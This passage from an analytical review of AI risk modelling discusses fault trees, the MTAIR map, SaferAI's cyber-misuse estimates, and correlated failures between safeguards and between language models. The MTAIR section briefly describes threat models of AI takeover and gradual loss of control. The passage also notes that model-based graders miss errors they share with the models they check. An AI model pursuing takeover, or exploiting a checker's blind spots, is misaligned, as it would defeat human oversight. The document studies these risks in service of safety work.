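The choice of gate can greatly change the calculated probability. Barrett and Baum give no numbers, so suppose that the measures before launch have a 30% chance of failing and the later ones 40%, independently of each other. If either set is enough, the goals are unsafe only when both fail, and the probability is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. If the AI needs both, one failure is enough, and the probability is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%. That is almost five times as high, with the same estimates for the individual measures. An analyst who considered the two gates equally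 likely would average the results and get 35%. The gates are also easy to confuse in words. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but their next sentence restates this with "and".

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, and Barrett and Baum give a reason to doubt this for their own tree. A seed AI built earlier might improve itself more slowly and be easier to contain, but people would have had less time to learn how to make its goals safe. An earlier date would then make one of the six conditions less likely and another more likely, and an AND gate can't represent that.

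The model's only links that cross between branches are arrows from safety measures to the events they could influence. Barrett and Baum borrow these arrows from influence diagrams, which combine chance events with decisions. Review boards for risky research, for example, have arrows to each type of seed AI project and to the case where developers use no containment. Encouraging safety research has 30 arrows, one for each way that attempts at safe goals could fail. But the arrows leave out some effects. Barrett and Baum warn in the text that enhancing human abilities could backfire if enhanced humans built an unsafe superintelligence, but the arrows from that measure go only to three ways in which a slow takeoff could escape its limits.

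Two researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute based the tree on published arguments, many of them speculative. The tree is detailed, but it has a single outcome at the top, so it can't show whether measures that affect that outcome would also affect cyberattacks or unemployment.

### Joining disputed premises in one model

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarizes a broader attempt to map the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, building on an earlier diagram by the researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The model covers possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, how quickly capabilities might then grow, whether training could produce systems that pursue their own goals, how much safety research would help, and how things could go wrong.

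One strand of the map concerns whether an advanced AI would behave as an agent. An agent would be more likely to try to modify itself or design a successor. If such changes are also feasible, very fast growth in capabilities becomes more plausible, which affects the probability of catastrophe. People who disagree about that probability can use the map to find the earlier premise they disagree on.

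An arrow from one premise to another in MTAIR means that information about the first should change the probability of the second, even if the first does not cause the second. For example, some of the model's inputs are analogies, such as comparisons with human evolution. Learning more about evolution might reasonably change someone's forecast for AI, but it would not change what AI does, so by the test of intervention that arrow is not a causal link. MTAIR is therefore partly a causal graph and partly a map of how beliefs support each other, and a funder who wants to know what an action would achieve has to separate the two.

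Unlike the other models, MTAIR connects different outcomes. One is a takeover by an AI, or a coalition led by one, whose goals conflict with human interests. Another is a slower loss of control in which nobody takes over. Both depend on some of the same earlier premises, so a new estimate for a shared premise can change the probability of both. Both outcomes are still catastrophes from very advanced AI, and the map does not cover harms such as fraud or discrimination.

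The project developed the model's structure much further than its probability estimates. The team built the model in Analytica, a program for decision models, and planned to fill it with experts' probabilities. To check first that experts meant the same things by the same words, the team developed an exercise in which they sort cards with technical terms into groups. As of 2021, the team had tried this only on its own members. The 2022 report presents the software as an initial version that can take probability estimates.

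One part did include probabilities. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis on automating such models, the team's software demonstration included an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who breaks the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises and gives each a probability. A single line of argument like this is much easier to quantify than a map of the whole debate. Carlsmith spent months on it, and the thesis looks for ways to extract similar structures from text automatically.

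### Scenarios with probabilities

Quantified models became more practical in 2025, around the time the EU Code of Practice began calling for companies to model the pathways of systemic risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method developed at the research organisation SaferAI. The method calculates risk from four quantities: the number of people or groups attempting an attack, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. It estimates the probability of success by splitting an attempt into steps that must all succeed.

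Suppose that 50 groups each make 4 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, it would be $80 million. Estimating the number of attempts and the success rate separately shows where the increase comes from, which matters because limiting the number of attempts may require different measures from making each one harder.

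Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios. In their cyber example, combining the types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities, too many to model, so they keep those that are plausible or have historical precedent and that capture the main ways AI helps attackers. They then estimate what each quantity would be without AI, mostly from past cases. Next they choose measurements of AI ability, usually benchmark scores, that might show how much a new AI model would change the estimates. Benchmarks don't measure harm directly, so somebody has to judge what the scores mean outside the test. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early risk models must rely heavily on experts for this, because many AI risks have no precedent.

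The experts estimate the probability that an attacker using an AI model completes a particular step, assuming that a given task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They first answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers, and the analysts combine the results.

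The analysts turn each range into a probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value for every quantity, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The result is a distribution of possible damages, from which the analysts can read the probability that a year's losses will exceed a given sum. The uncertainty from a wide range at an early step carries through to this result, whereas multiplying best guesses would hide it.

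*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. Four cybersecurity experts helped choose the scenarios, and nine took part in estimating the effect of AI. The team also used language models to produce estimates, and one expert checked these for implausible values. Murray and colleagues report a small test of whether such reviews catch mistakes. They altered 3 of the 12 probabilities a reviewer was due to check, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and planted mistakes.

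The links in these models are causal and have strengths, which the catalogues lack. But they connect the steps of one scenario, and the method discourages more complicated connections. Murray and colleagues avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path, because such dependencies make the model harder to estimate. They do not claim that the method suits diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market, which is the central event in Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control.

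Dependence is also a problem inside a single scenario. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current models treat their quantities as independent and that this is rarely justified. An AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Suppose that each of two steps has either a 20% or a 60% chance of success, and that experts consider both values equally likely. If the two steps vary independently, there is a 25% chance that both are at the high value, and the average probability of completing both steps is 16%. If one underlying ability determines both, those figures rise to 50% and 20%, even though the average for each step is 40% in both cases.

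Bayesian networks can represent this kind of dependence. Such a network is a directed acyclic graph in which each point has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Several of the same authors had earlier proposed one for deciding when an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a limit that should trigger action, such as pausing a model's release. Its points include defences as well as threats. The tables grow quickly, from 8 probabilities for a point with three yes-or-no causes to 1,024 for one with ten. A standard network also can't contain feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

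### How much these models link different risks

These models generally describe the steps within a risk in much more detail than the links between risks. A company that rushes its testing might release a chatbot that gives false medical advice, leaks health records and helps with cyberattacks. AIRO has the terms to record all three effects, but someone would have to enter them. Chin's geopolitical pathway starts with an AI race, which could plausibly explain the rush, but its arrows lead to war rather than to careless releases. In the SaferAI models, rushed testing could only affect the quantities in a cyber scenario, so the false medical advice and leaked records would be left out.

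MTAIR is the main exception, but its breadth left it with unclear arrows and few numbers. Barrett and Baum offer a partial exception by connecting one safety measure to many branches. Touzet and colleagues offer another by arguing that a model of a cyber risk in one system should allow for the attack spreading to others, but this spread is still within one kind of risk.

There are good reasons to model risks separately. Cybersecurity experts can estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, but have no special knowledge of whether it would start a war. Linking risks would also require many more judgements, and some workshop participants already doubted whether the available data could support more complex models of single risks. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus that the field should expect many models rather than a single unified one, since different decisions need different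 models. They add that two models can give different estimates of the damage and still show the same safety measure to be best.

This argument works when all the measures being compared act on the same risk. It is weaker for a funder choosing between stronger cyber defences and longer testing before release. A cyber model would count only the cyber benefits of longer testing, and adding up the results of separate models would capture the other benefits only if each model included testing. The separate totals also couldn't show how often the failures would happen together. Common building blocks would help because analysts could then recognise the same cause in two models. Jackson and colleagues suggest developing them and name MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of cyberattack methods, as one starting point. They know of no equivalent for weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation or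 loss of control.

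## Shared causes and correlated failures

Suppose a company puts two safeguards on its medical chatbot. A filter blocks answers that contain a dangerous dose, and a separate program compares each dose with a table of safe ones. Each safeguard misses 1% of dangerous answers. An analyst who multiplies the two probabilities concludes that both safeguards miss the same answer once in 10,000 dangerous answers.

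Multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent. In general, the probability that both fail is the probability that the filter fails times the probability that the dose checker fails when the filter has failed. A list with a score for each safeguard omits the second probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that both fail could therefore be as high as 0.01, a hundred times the analyst's estimate.

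A shared cause can raise the true figure well above that estimate. Suppose 4% of the dangerous answers give the dose in teaspoons, each safeguard independently misses a quarter of these, and both catch all the others, which give the dose in milligrams. Each safeguard still misses 1% of dangerous answers overall. But both miss a teaspoon answer with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so together they miss 0.25% of all dangerous answers, which is 25 times the analyst's estimate of 0.01%.

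For two safeguards with the same weak points, the general formula is

P(both fail) = (average of p)² + variance of p

where p is the probability that one safeguard fails under particular conditions. The analyst's multiplication gives only the squared average. Any condition that makes both safeguards worse at the same time adds to the variance. If the weak points differ, the covariance of the two failure probabilities replaces the variance, and it can be negative. A filter that missed only teaspoons and a checker that missed only brand names would let the same answer through only if it contained both, so the pair could do better than independent safeguards.

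### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with this problem, because a reactor's backup pumps are of little use if a single flood or maintenance error disables them all. They call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed fraction of each part's failures, called beta, affects all the redundant parts at once and that the rest are independent.

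If each of two parts fails with probability Q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability of two separate failures. For the chatbot's safeguards, Q is 0.01. With a beta of 0.1, the probability of a shared failure is 0.001, and the probability of two separate failures is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, roughly eleven times the figure for independent safeguards. More than nine tenths of that total comes from the shared failure.

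The choice of beta also changes which improvement looks best, as the formula shows when applied to three changes the company could make.

| Change | P(all fail), independent | P(all fail), beta of 0.1 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| Add a third safeguard of the same kind | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| Halve each safeguard's failure probability | 0.000025 | 0.00052 |
| Halve beta | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |

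An analyst who assumes independence would add the third safeguard, expecting it to cut the risk a hundredfold, and would see no value in reducing beta. With shared failures included, the third safeguard cuts the risk by only 7%, while halving beta cuts it by 45%. A third safeguard unaffected by the shared cause would help far more. If a pharmacist who always notices teaspoons read each answer and missed 1% of dangerous ones for unrelated reasons, the probability would fall from 0.00108 to about 0.00001.

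The model is crude when there are more than two parts, because a shared cause may disable two pumps out of four. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants now mostly use the alpha-factor or multiple Greek letter models, which have separate parameters for failures that disable two parts, three parts and so on. These models need more data, but reactor operators have decades of records on pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable records for the safeguards on AI systems, so a beta for the chatbot would be largely a guess, though even a beta of 0.01 would double the analyst's estimate.

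### Programs that different people wrote

An obvious way to lower beta is to have different people build each safeguard without talking to one another. Software engineers tried this with N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same requirements, and the system runs all the versions and acts on the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority should almost never be wrong. Engineers were already relying on separately written programs in the 1980s, including for the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310.

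*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Students in advanced classes, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that had to read radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, which differed so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

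Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level by a wide margin.

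The discrepancy grows with the number of programs that fail together. Three or more programs failed on 704 of the million inputs, although their individual failure rates imply fewer than one such input. Eight programs failed together on two inputs. A small error in the assumption about pairs can therefore become a very large error for bigger groups.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. In one case, programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another failed 37 times, and every time the second failed, so did the first. The most likely shared cause is that parts of the problem were hard for everyone. When asked which parts had given them the most trouble,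 the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers. Poor instructions don't explain the shared faults, since the requirements had been through an earlier experiment and Knight and Leveson found nothing ambiguous in them. Having the same teachers doesn't explain them either, because the common faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

The difficulty of the input is an easy cause to leave out of a causal graph. An analyst might draw separate points for the two teams, their tools and their training, find nothing in common, and conclude that the programs are independent. The graph would also need a point for input difficulty.

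The experiment started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students. They objected that the programs were small, that the students who wrote them had followed no strict development process, and that testing had been inadequate. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair among 82 early faults was identical.

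In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They had seen this in their own data, and they found no sign that the Los Angeles team had tested whether failures coincided. They also reported that a NASA-led group, which included one of their critics, had reached the same conclusion with 20 programs, using a method close to the one the critics recommended. This is one side's account, but the NASA result is a good reason to accept its main point. The complaint about size is harder to dismiss, since none of these experiments came close to the scale of real aircraft software.

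Knight and Leveson's conclusion was more modest than the dispute sometimes made it seem. Their figures show that N-version programming helped, and they never claimed it was useless. A single program failed on average about 700 times per million inputs, while a system of three failed about 40 times, a roughly 17-fold improvement that many engineers would welcome. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. The danger is that engineers will assume the larger improvement and, for example, skip other tests.

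Testing cannot easily show whether failures are independent when the required reliability is extreme. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at that level and that arguments from judgement are too weak to replace them. Critical aircraft systems must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. At that rate, a single system would run for more than 100,000 years, on average, before failing. The same problem applies to any AI safeguard meant to prevent a very rare disaster.

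### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with this approach again. Companies also use one model to check another's answers, which is N-version programming with two versions. How well both practices work depends on how often the models fail on the same inputs.

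Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured correlations between models' errors using three datasets. The first contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. The second contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For the third, the team had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions and compared some of the ratings with human ones.

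For the multiple-choice questions, the team measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They left out questions both models got right because good models will often agree on those anyway. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

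Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added nearly 8 points on the Hugging Face data, the only dataset with that information. These results would be expected if shared components cause models to agree. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the team controlled for these similarities. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models, a much larger effect than having the same maker. Kim and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues, who used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

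A buyer who chooses the best models from two companies may therefore get less diversity than expected. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two, so a causal graph built from public information would have shown them as separate.

The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it is not a beta factor. Both kinds of correlation weaken a checker. In an invented example, a chatbot and its checker each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and the checker approves an answer only if it would have chosen the same one. If the errors are independent and the wrong choices random, the checker approves a wrong answer on 0.33% of questions. If the two models instead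 choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the rate is 0.6%. If they also tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 5% of all questions, the rate rises to 3%.

There is some evidence that models fail on the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in its sample got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Even if each model had been wrong 80% of the time, independent errors would have produced only about three such questions. On some of the 160, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, while on others they were more divided. Some of the questions may have a mistake in the answer key, which would be a shared cause in the test, not in the models. Hard or misleading questions would have the same effect as the hard parts of the anti-missile problem.

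Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their measure. It treats all wrong answers alike, but some are more tempting than others, and a stronger model may make only the tempting errors. This could account for part of the link between accuracy and agreement. The models are also old, with the most recent ones in the résumé test dating from 2024, so the exact percentages may not hold for current systems. Multiple-choice questions also test only a narrow part of what those systems do.

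Shared errors can weaken oversight. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The overestimate was often larger for models from the same company. A company that relied on such a checker would therefore get test results that overstated its chatbot's accuracy, and would have the least warning about mistakes that both models make.

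### When everyone uses the same model

Researchers have studied algorithmic monoculture most closely in hiring, where many firms may use the same model to choose applicants. An employer that wrongly rejects an applicant does limited harm if others decide differently, but if all of them use the same software, one mistake can exclude the applicant from every job.

Kim and colleagues simulated this with their résumé ratings. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When every firm used the same model, 75% got none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, all 20 firms still rejected about 20% of applicants. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not every rejection was an error, but having many different models on the market did not make the decisions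 independent.

Whether the correlation is harmful depends on what happens after the decisions are made. In a further simulation, each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one job. Monoculture didn't change how many people could be hired. Applicants who got jobs got ones they liked better, because the same people received several offers to choose from. Monoculture also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one when choices were random, but about twice as likely when all firms shared a single model.

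Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, because they missed good applicants that the model misjudged. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models were more correlated than a random selection, but their accuracy made up for the lost diversity. A regulator who tried only to minimise correlation could therefore make hiring worse.

An arrow from "many firms use the same model" to "applicants wrongly rejected" doesn't give enough information to set priorities. Sharing a model might leave the average number of wrong rejections unchanged, but it changes who suffers them and whether they all fall on the same person. A score for expected harm would miss this unless whoever set the score considered ten rejections of one applicant worse than one rejection each for ten applicants.

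### The Gaussian copula

Analysts who find that failures are correlated may respond only by adding a correlation figure to their model. Banks did something like this before the 2007–08 financial crisis, using a family of models called Gaussian copulas.

A copula is a mathematical function that combines separate probabilities into a joint probability. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) explain in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* that Gaussian copulas estimate the probability of different losses on a pool of loans or bonds. Banks used them for collateralised debt obligations, securities that divide the income and losses from such a pool into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses. The highest loses money only if very many borrowers default, so its value depends heavily on how likely they are to default together.

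In the simplest version, each borrower i has a hidden score:

Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M is a shared factor, such as the state of the economy, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the normal distribution. The borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets to match that borrower's probability of default. The correlation ρ controls how much the shared factor matters. At ρ = 0 the defaults are independent, and at ρ = 1 borrowers with the same threshold default together.

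When correlated failures are modelled with a normal distribution, they get closer to independence as they become rarer. Suppose two loans each default with probability 0.01 and have a correlation of 0.3. The chance that both default is about 0.00056, so if one defaults, the other has about a 5.6% chance of defaulting too. If each loan's default probability is 0.0001 instead and the correlation is the same, that chance falls to about 0.4%. In a beta-factor model with a beta of 0.1, the corresponding chance stays at 10% or more however rare the failures are. Two analysts using these different models could therefore agree about ordinary conditions and still differ 25-fold on how likely one rare failure is to be accompanied by another.

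Modellers knew well before 2008 that the Gaussian copula had problems. *A device for being able to book P&L*, also by MacKenzie and Spears (2014), draws on interviews from before the crisis in which five modellers gave their opinion of it. Four were critical. Even the fifth, who came closest to defending it, said that it "doesn't have fat tails", meaning that it tends to underestimate how often extreme events happen. If the model had been right, one correlation figure for a pool would also have explained the prices of all its tranches, but modellers always needed a higher figure for the highest tranche than for the middle ones. They adjusted the figure for each tranche until the model matched the market, which hid the problem without fixing it.

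Banks kept using the model partly because bonuses, risk controls and pricing depended on it. A trader whose model differed too much from the accountants' could lose immediate credit for the expected profit on a deal, and this credit affected bonuses. Risk controllers might also judge the trader's positions unsafe. Most banks used the same model, which created a kind of monoculture and made the model a good guide to what others would pay.

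*Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009) popularised the view that the formula brought down the financial system and that users had largely ignored warnings about its limits. MacKenzie and Spears agree that the model played a part but think this story needs qualifying, because the modellers they interviewed were not naive about the model. The formula should not be blamed for the whole crisis, but its single correlation figure gave no reason why borrowers might default together, such as a nationwide fall in house prices. Anyone trying to prevent the defaults, or to notice that conditions had changed, needed to know the cause.

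AI safeguards present a similar problem. A company could measure how often its filter and dose checker fail together on ordinary questions, find a low correlation, and use it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But the conditions behind a catastrophe, such as an attacker who knows how both safeguards work, might not appear in those questions.

### The outages of November 2026

People can also see a shared cause where none exists. In November 2026, technical problems hit Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, where a communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the failures set off conspiracy theories on social media. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages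 were linked or that criminals had caused them.

Independent failures sometimes cluster by chance. Suppose that major organisations together have an average of two serious outages a month, occurring at random. About one month in 19 would then have five or more. The true rate may be quite different, but a month with five outages is by itself weak evidence of a common cause. News coverage can also make outages look more clustered than they are, because journalists are more likely to report smaller outages after a big one.

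There is a possible indirect connection. AI tools have been finding new security flaws, and organisations are rushing to fix them before attackers can use them. Grantham-Philips and colleagues point out that this rush can itself cause glitches, and that the November problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. A surge in newly discovered flaws could therefore have raised the chance of an outage at many organisations in the same month, even if no outage triggered another. In a causal graph, the surge would be a shared cause with an arrow to each organisation's outages, and the hurried patching would be a safety measure with a harmful side effect.

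The evidence for that arrow is thin so far. Investigators could test it by checking which of the outages followed a security patch, whether the patch fixed a flaw that AI had found, and whether organisations patching faster than usual had more outages than others. Until then, the arrow is best marked as a hypothesis.

What companies should do depends on whether the outages shared a cause. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds the outages more alarming because they weren't attacks. If hurried patching caused several of them, better testing of patches would reduce the risk at many organisations at once, whereas stronger defences against hackers would have done little. If the outages were unrelated, each organisation has to find the cause of its own.

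## Cascades and feedback loops between risks

When failures form a cascade rather than share a cause, preventing the first also prevents some of the later ones. To estimate how many, analysts need to know the strength of each link and have a method that works even when the links form a loop.

### A loop with two risks

Suppose the company with the medical chatbot can have two problems, a dangerous fault in the chatbot (A) and a hurried update that skips some of the usual tests (B). In any month, outside causes produce a fault with probability 0.10 and a hurried update, for instance after a security warning, with probability 0.05. A fault leads to a hurried update half the time, because the company wants to fix it quickly, and a hurried update introduces a new fault one time in five.

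The simplest model adds each problem's direct probability to the contribution from the other:

A = 0.10 + 0.2 × B

B = 0.05 + 0.5 × A

Substituting the second equation into the first gives A = 0.11 + 0.1 × A. So A is 0.11 / 0.9, or about 0.122, and B is about 0.111. A list of direct probabilities would show faults as twice as likely as hurried updates, but with the links included they are almost equally likely.

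The 0.11 is the sum of 0.10 for faults with outside causes and 0.01 for faults caused by updates that were hurried for outside reasons. These faults can start a loop, in which a fault leads to an update, the update to another fault, and so on. The loop's weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so each trip round it adds a tenth as much as the one before. Dividing by 0.9, which is 1 − 0.1, includes all these trips in the total.

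If faults and updates can happen more than once, these sums give the average number of each, which is higher than the probability of at least one. The exact probability is 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.109 for at least one fault and 0.0975 for at least one hurried update. The linear sum is too high mainly because it includes repeat faults, which add to the number of faults but not to the chance of having any. It also counts some faults twice, when an outside cause and a hurried update would each have produced one, but this adds only a little.

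The double counting becomes negligible when the direct probabilities are small, but the repeats still matter because they depend on the weight of the loop. If both direct probabilities were a tenth as large, the sum would still be about 11% too high. The approximation is good only when the loop's weight is small too.

The approximation fails completely as the combined weight, w, approaches one, because the equations multiply the effect of any outside cause by 1 / (1 − w). This multiplier is 2 when w is 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. If each problem triggered the other with weight 0.95, the sum for faults would be 1.51, which is impossible for a probability. The true chance of at least one fault would be only 0.143. The 1.51 still makes sense as the average number of faults per month, since most months would have none and a few would have a long series of faults and hurried repairs.

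At a weight of one, each fault leads on average to one more, and the sum has no finite value. In practice, something outside the equations would end the series, such as the company taking the chatbot offline. Above one, the equations have a solution again, but it is negative, so software that solves them without checking the weight could return a meaningless number.

### How losses spread between banks

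Fixed weights are too simple when the effect of a failure depends on its size. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) studies this problem in debts between banks, extending a model that Eisenberg and Noe published in 2001. Each bank has income from its own investments and repayments from other banks. It first pays its senior creditors, such as depositors and the tax authorities, then divides what is left among the banks it owes, in proportion to the debts. A bank that cannot pay everyone in full defaults.

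What one bank can pay depends on what the others pay it, so the model solves for a set of payments that are consistent with each other. One way to find them is to assume at first that every bank pays in full. The analyst then works out which banks fall short, reduces their payments, and checks whether the banks that now receive less can still pay. Repeating these steps until no payment changes gives the clearing payments.

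Suppose four banks each earn 10, owe depositors 8, owe other banks 10 and are due 10 from other banks, so each can lose 2 before it defaults. The debts between banks form a ring, with each bank owing its 10 to the next. If Bank 1 loses 5 of its income, it has 15 in total, pays its depositors 8 and has 7 left for Bank 2. Bank 2 then has 17, pays its depositors 8 and has 9 left for Bank 3. Bank 3 receives 1 less than it was due but can still pay in full, so only Banks 1 and 2 default.

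If Bank 1 instead owed a third of its debt to each of the other three, each would receive 1 less than it was due. All three could afford this, so only Bank 1 would default. A larger loss changes the comparison.

| Pattern of debts | Defaults if Bank 1 loses 5 | Defaults if Bank 1 loses 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 4 |
| Every bank owes every other equally | 1 | 4 |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 2 |

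The four banks can together absorb a loss of 8. When the loss is 5, dense connections spread it thinly enough for the healthy banks to survive. When it is 9, the same connections cause every bank to default. Connecting the banks in separate pairs would save two of them from the loss of 9, but Bank 1's depositors would lose 5 instead of 1.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this for banks with equal total claims and debts, if the debts between them are large enough. When one bank loses less than the number of banks times the amount each can spare, the fully connected network is the most stable and the ring the least. When the loss is larger than that, both are the least stable, and networks whose parts are only weakly tied to each other do better. They measure stability by the number of defaults because a defaulting bank has to abandon a long-term project, which is a loss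 to society on top of the original one.

A causal graph with one fixed number on each arrow would not show this reversal. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that when the effects between members of a network are linear, the ring is as stable as any other network in which all members have equal ties. They also warn that popular measures of a bank's centrality may fail to identify the most dangerous banks. Ranking AI risks by their position in a graph could likewise fail to identify the most dangerous risks.

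The theorem is about debts, so it doesn't give the threshold for any AI system, but other systems that share a burden may behave similarly. For example, poisons helplines that pass their overflow calls to each other can cover for one that is short of staff, but if a faulty chatbot causes overdoses across the country, passing calls on could leave every helpline with a queue.

### A cascade model fitted to global risks

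In *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2015) tried to estimate how strongly real risks trigger each other. They took 50 risks from the World Economic Forum's 2013 report on global risks, ranging from severe income disparity to cyberattacks. More than 1,000 experts had scored each risk's likelihood from 1 to 5 and named up to ten pairs of risks that influence each other most. The team linked two risks if at least one expert had named the pair. This produced 515 links, or 42% of all possible pairs.

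The team then built a history to compare with the model. They used news reports, academic articles, websites and Wikipedia to decide whether each risk was active in each month from 2000 to 2012, which gave 7,800 entries.

The researchers compare their model to house fires in a city. A house can catch fire by itself or from a burning neighbour, but rebuilding it doesn't depend on the neighbours. Similarly, an inactive risk can start by itself or through an active risk linked to it, and an active risk can end. Three numbers set how strongly risks tend to start by themselves, trigger linked risks and continue, and experts' likelihood scores adjust all three for each risk. The researchers chose the values that made the recorded history most probable.

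The links between risks improved the model's fit, but less than the likelihood scores did, and a scored list already contains those scores. In the 2013 preprint of the study, Szymanski and colleagues report a log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded history) of −415.6 with the links and −420.1 without them. The history is therefore about 90 times as probable under the model with links, a difference that is significant at the 1% level. A cruder model, which treats all risks and all pairs of risks alike, gets −437.1. Adding the likelihood scores alone thus raised the log-likelihood by 17 points, and adding the links raised it by another 4.5.

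The team also ranked the risks by contagion potential, the average number of other risks that one active risk would trigger. Severe income disparity came first, followed by chronic fiscal imbalances, rising greenhouse gas emissions, water supply crises and failure to adapt to climate change. The five most likely risks are the same except in fifth place, which goes to population ageing. The two measures differ more for other risks, such as cyberattacks, which are quite likely to start but have little contagion potential.

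The top risks by likelihood and by influence nearly match, but this is weak evidence that likelihood is a good guide to influence, because the model's assumptions partly produce the match. In the model, a risk with a higher likelihood score also lasts longer once it starts, which gives it more time to trigger others.

The model with links has about 13.8 risks active at a time, and the model without them has 10.75. This difference of about three understates the estimated effect of cutting the links, because the team fitted the two models separately. In the model without links, risks start on their own more than twice as readily, which makes up for the missing links. Cutting the links in the fitted network and changing nothing else would bring the number below 10.75.

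The links are the weakest part of the study. They have no direction, so the model can't distinguish income disparity causing fiscal imbalances from the reverse. The number of experts who named a pair made no difference to the fit, so agreement among many experts was no more informative than one expert's opinion. The model might also count it as contagion when two risks with a shared cause start in successive months, even if neither triggered the other.

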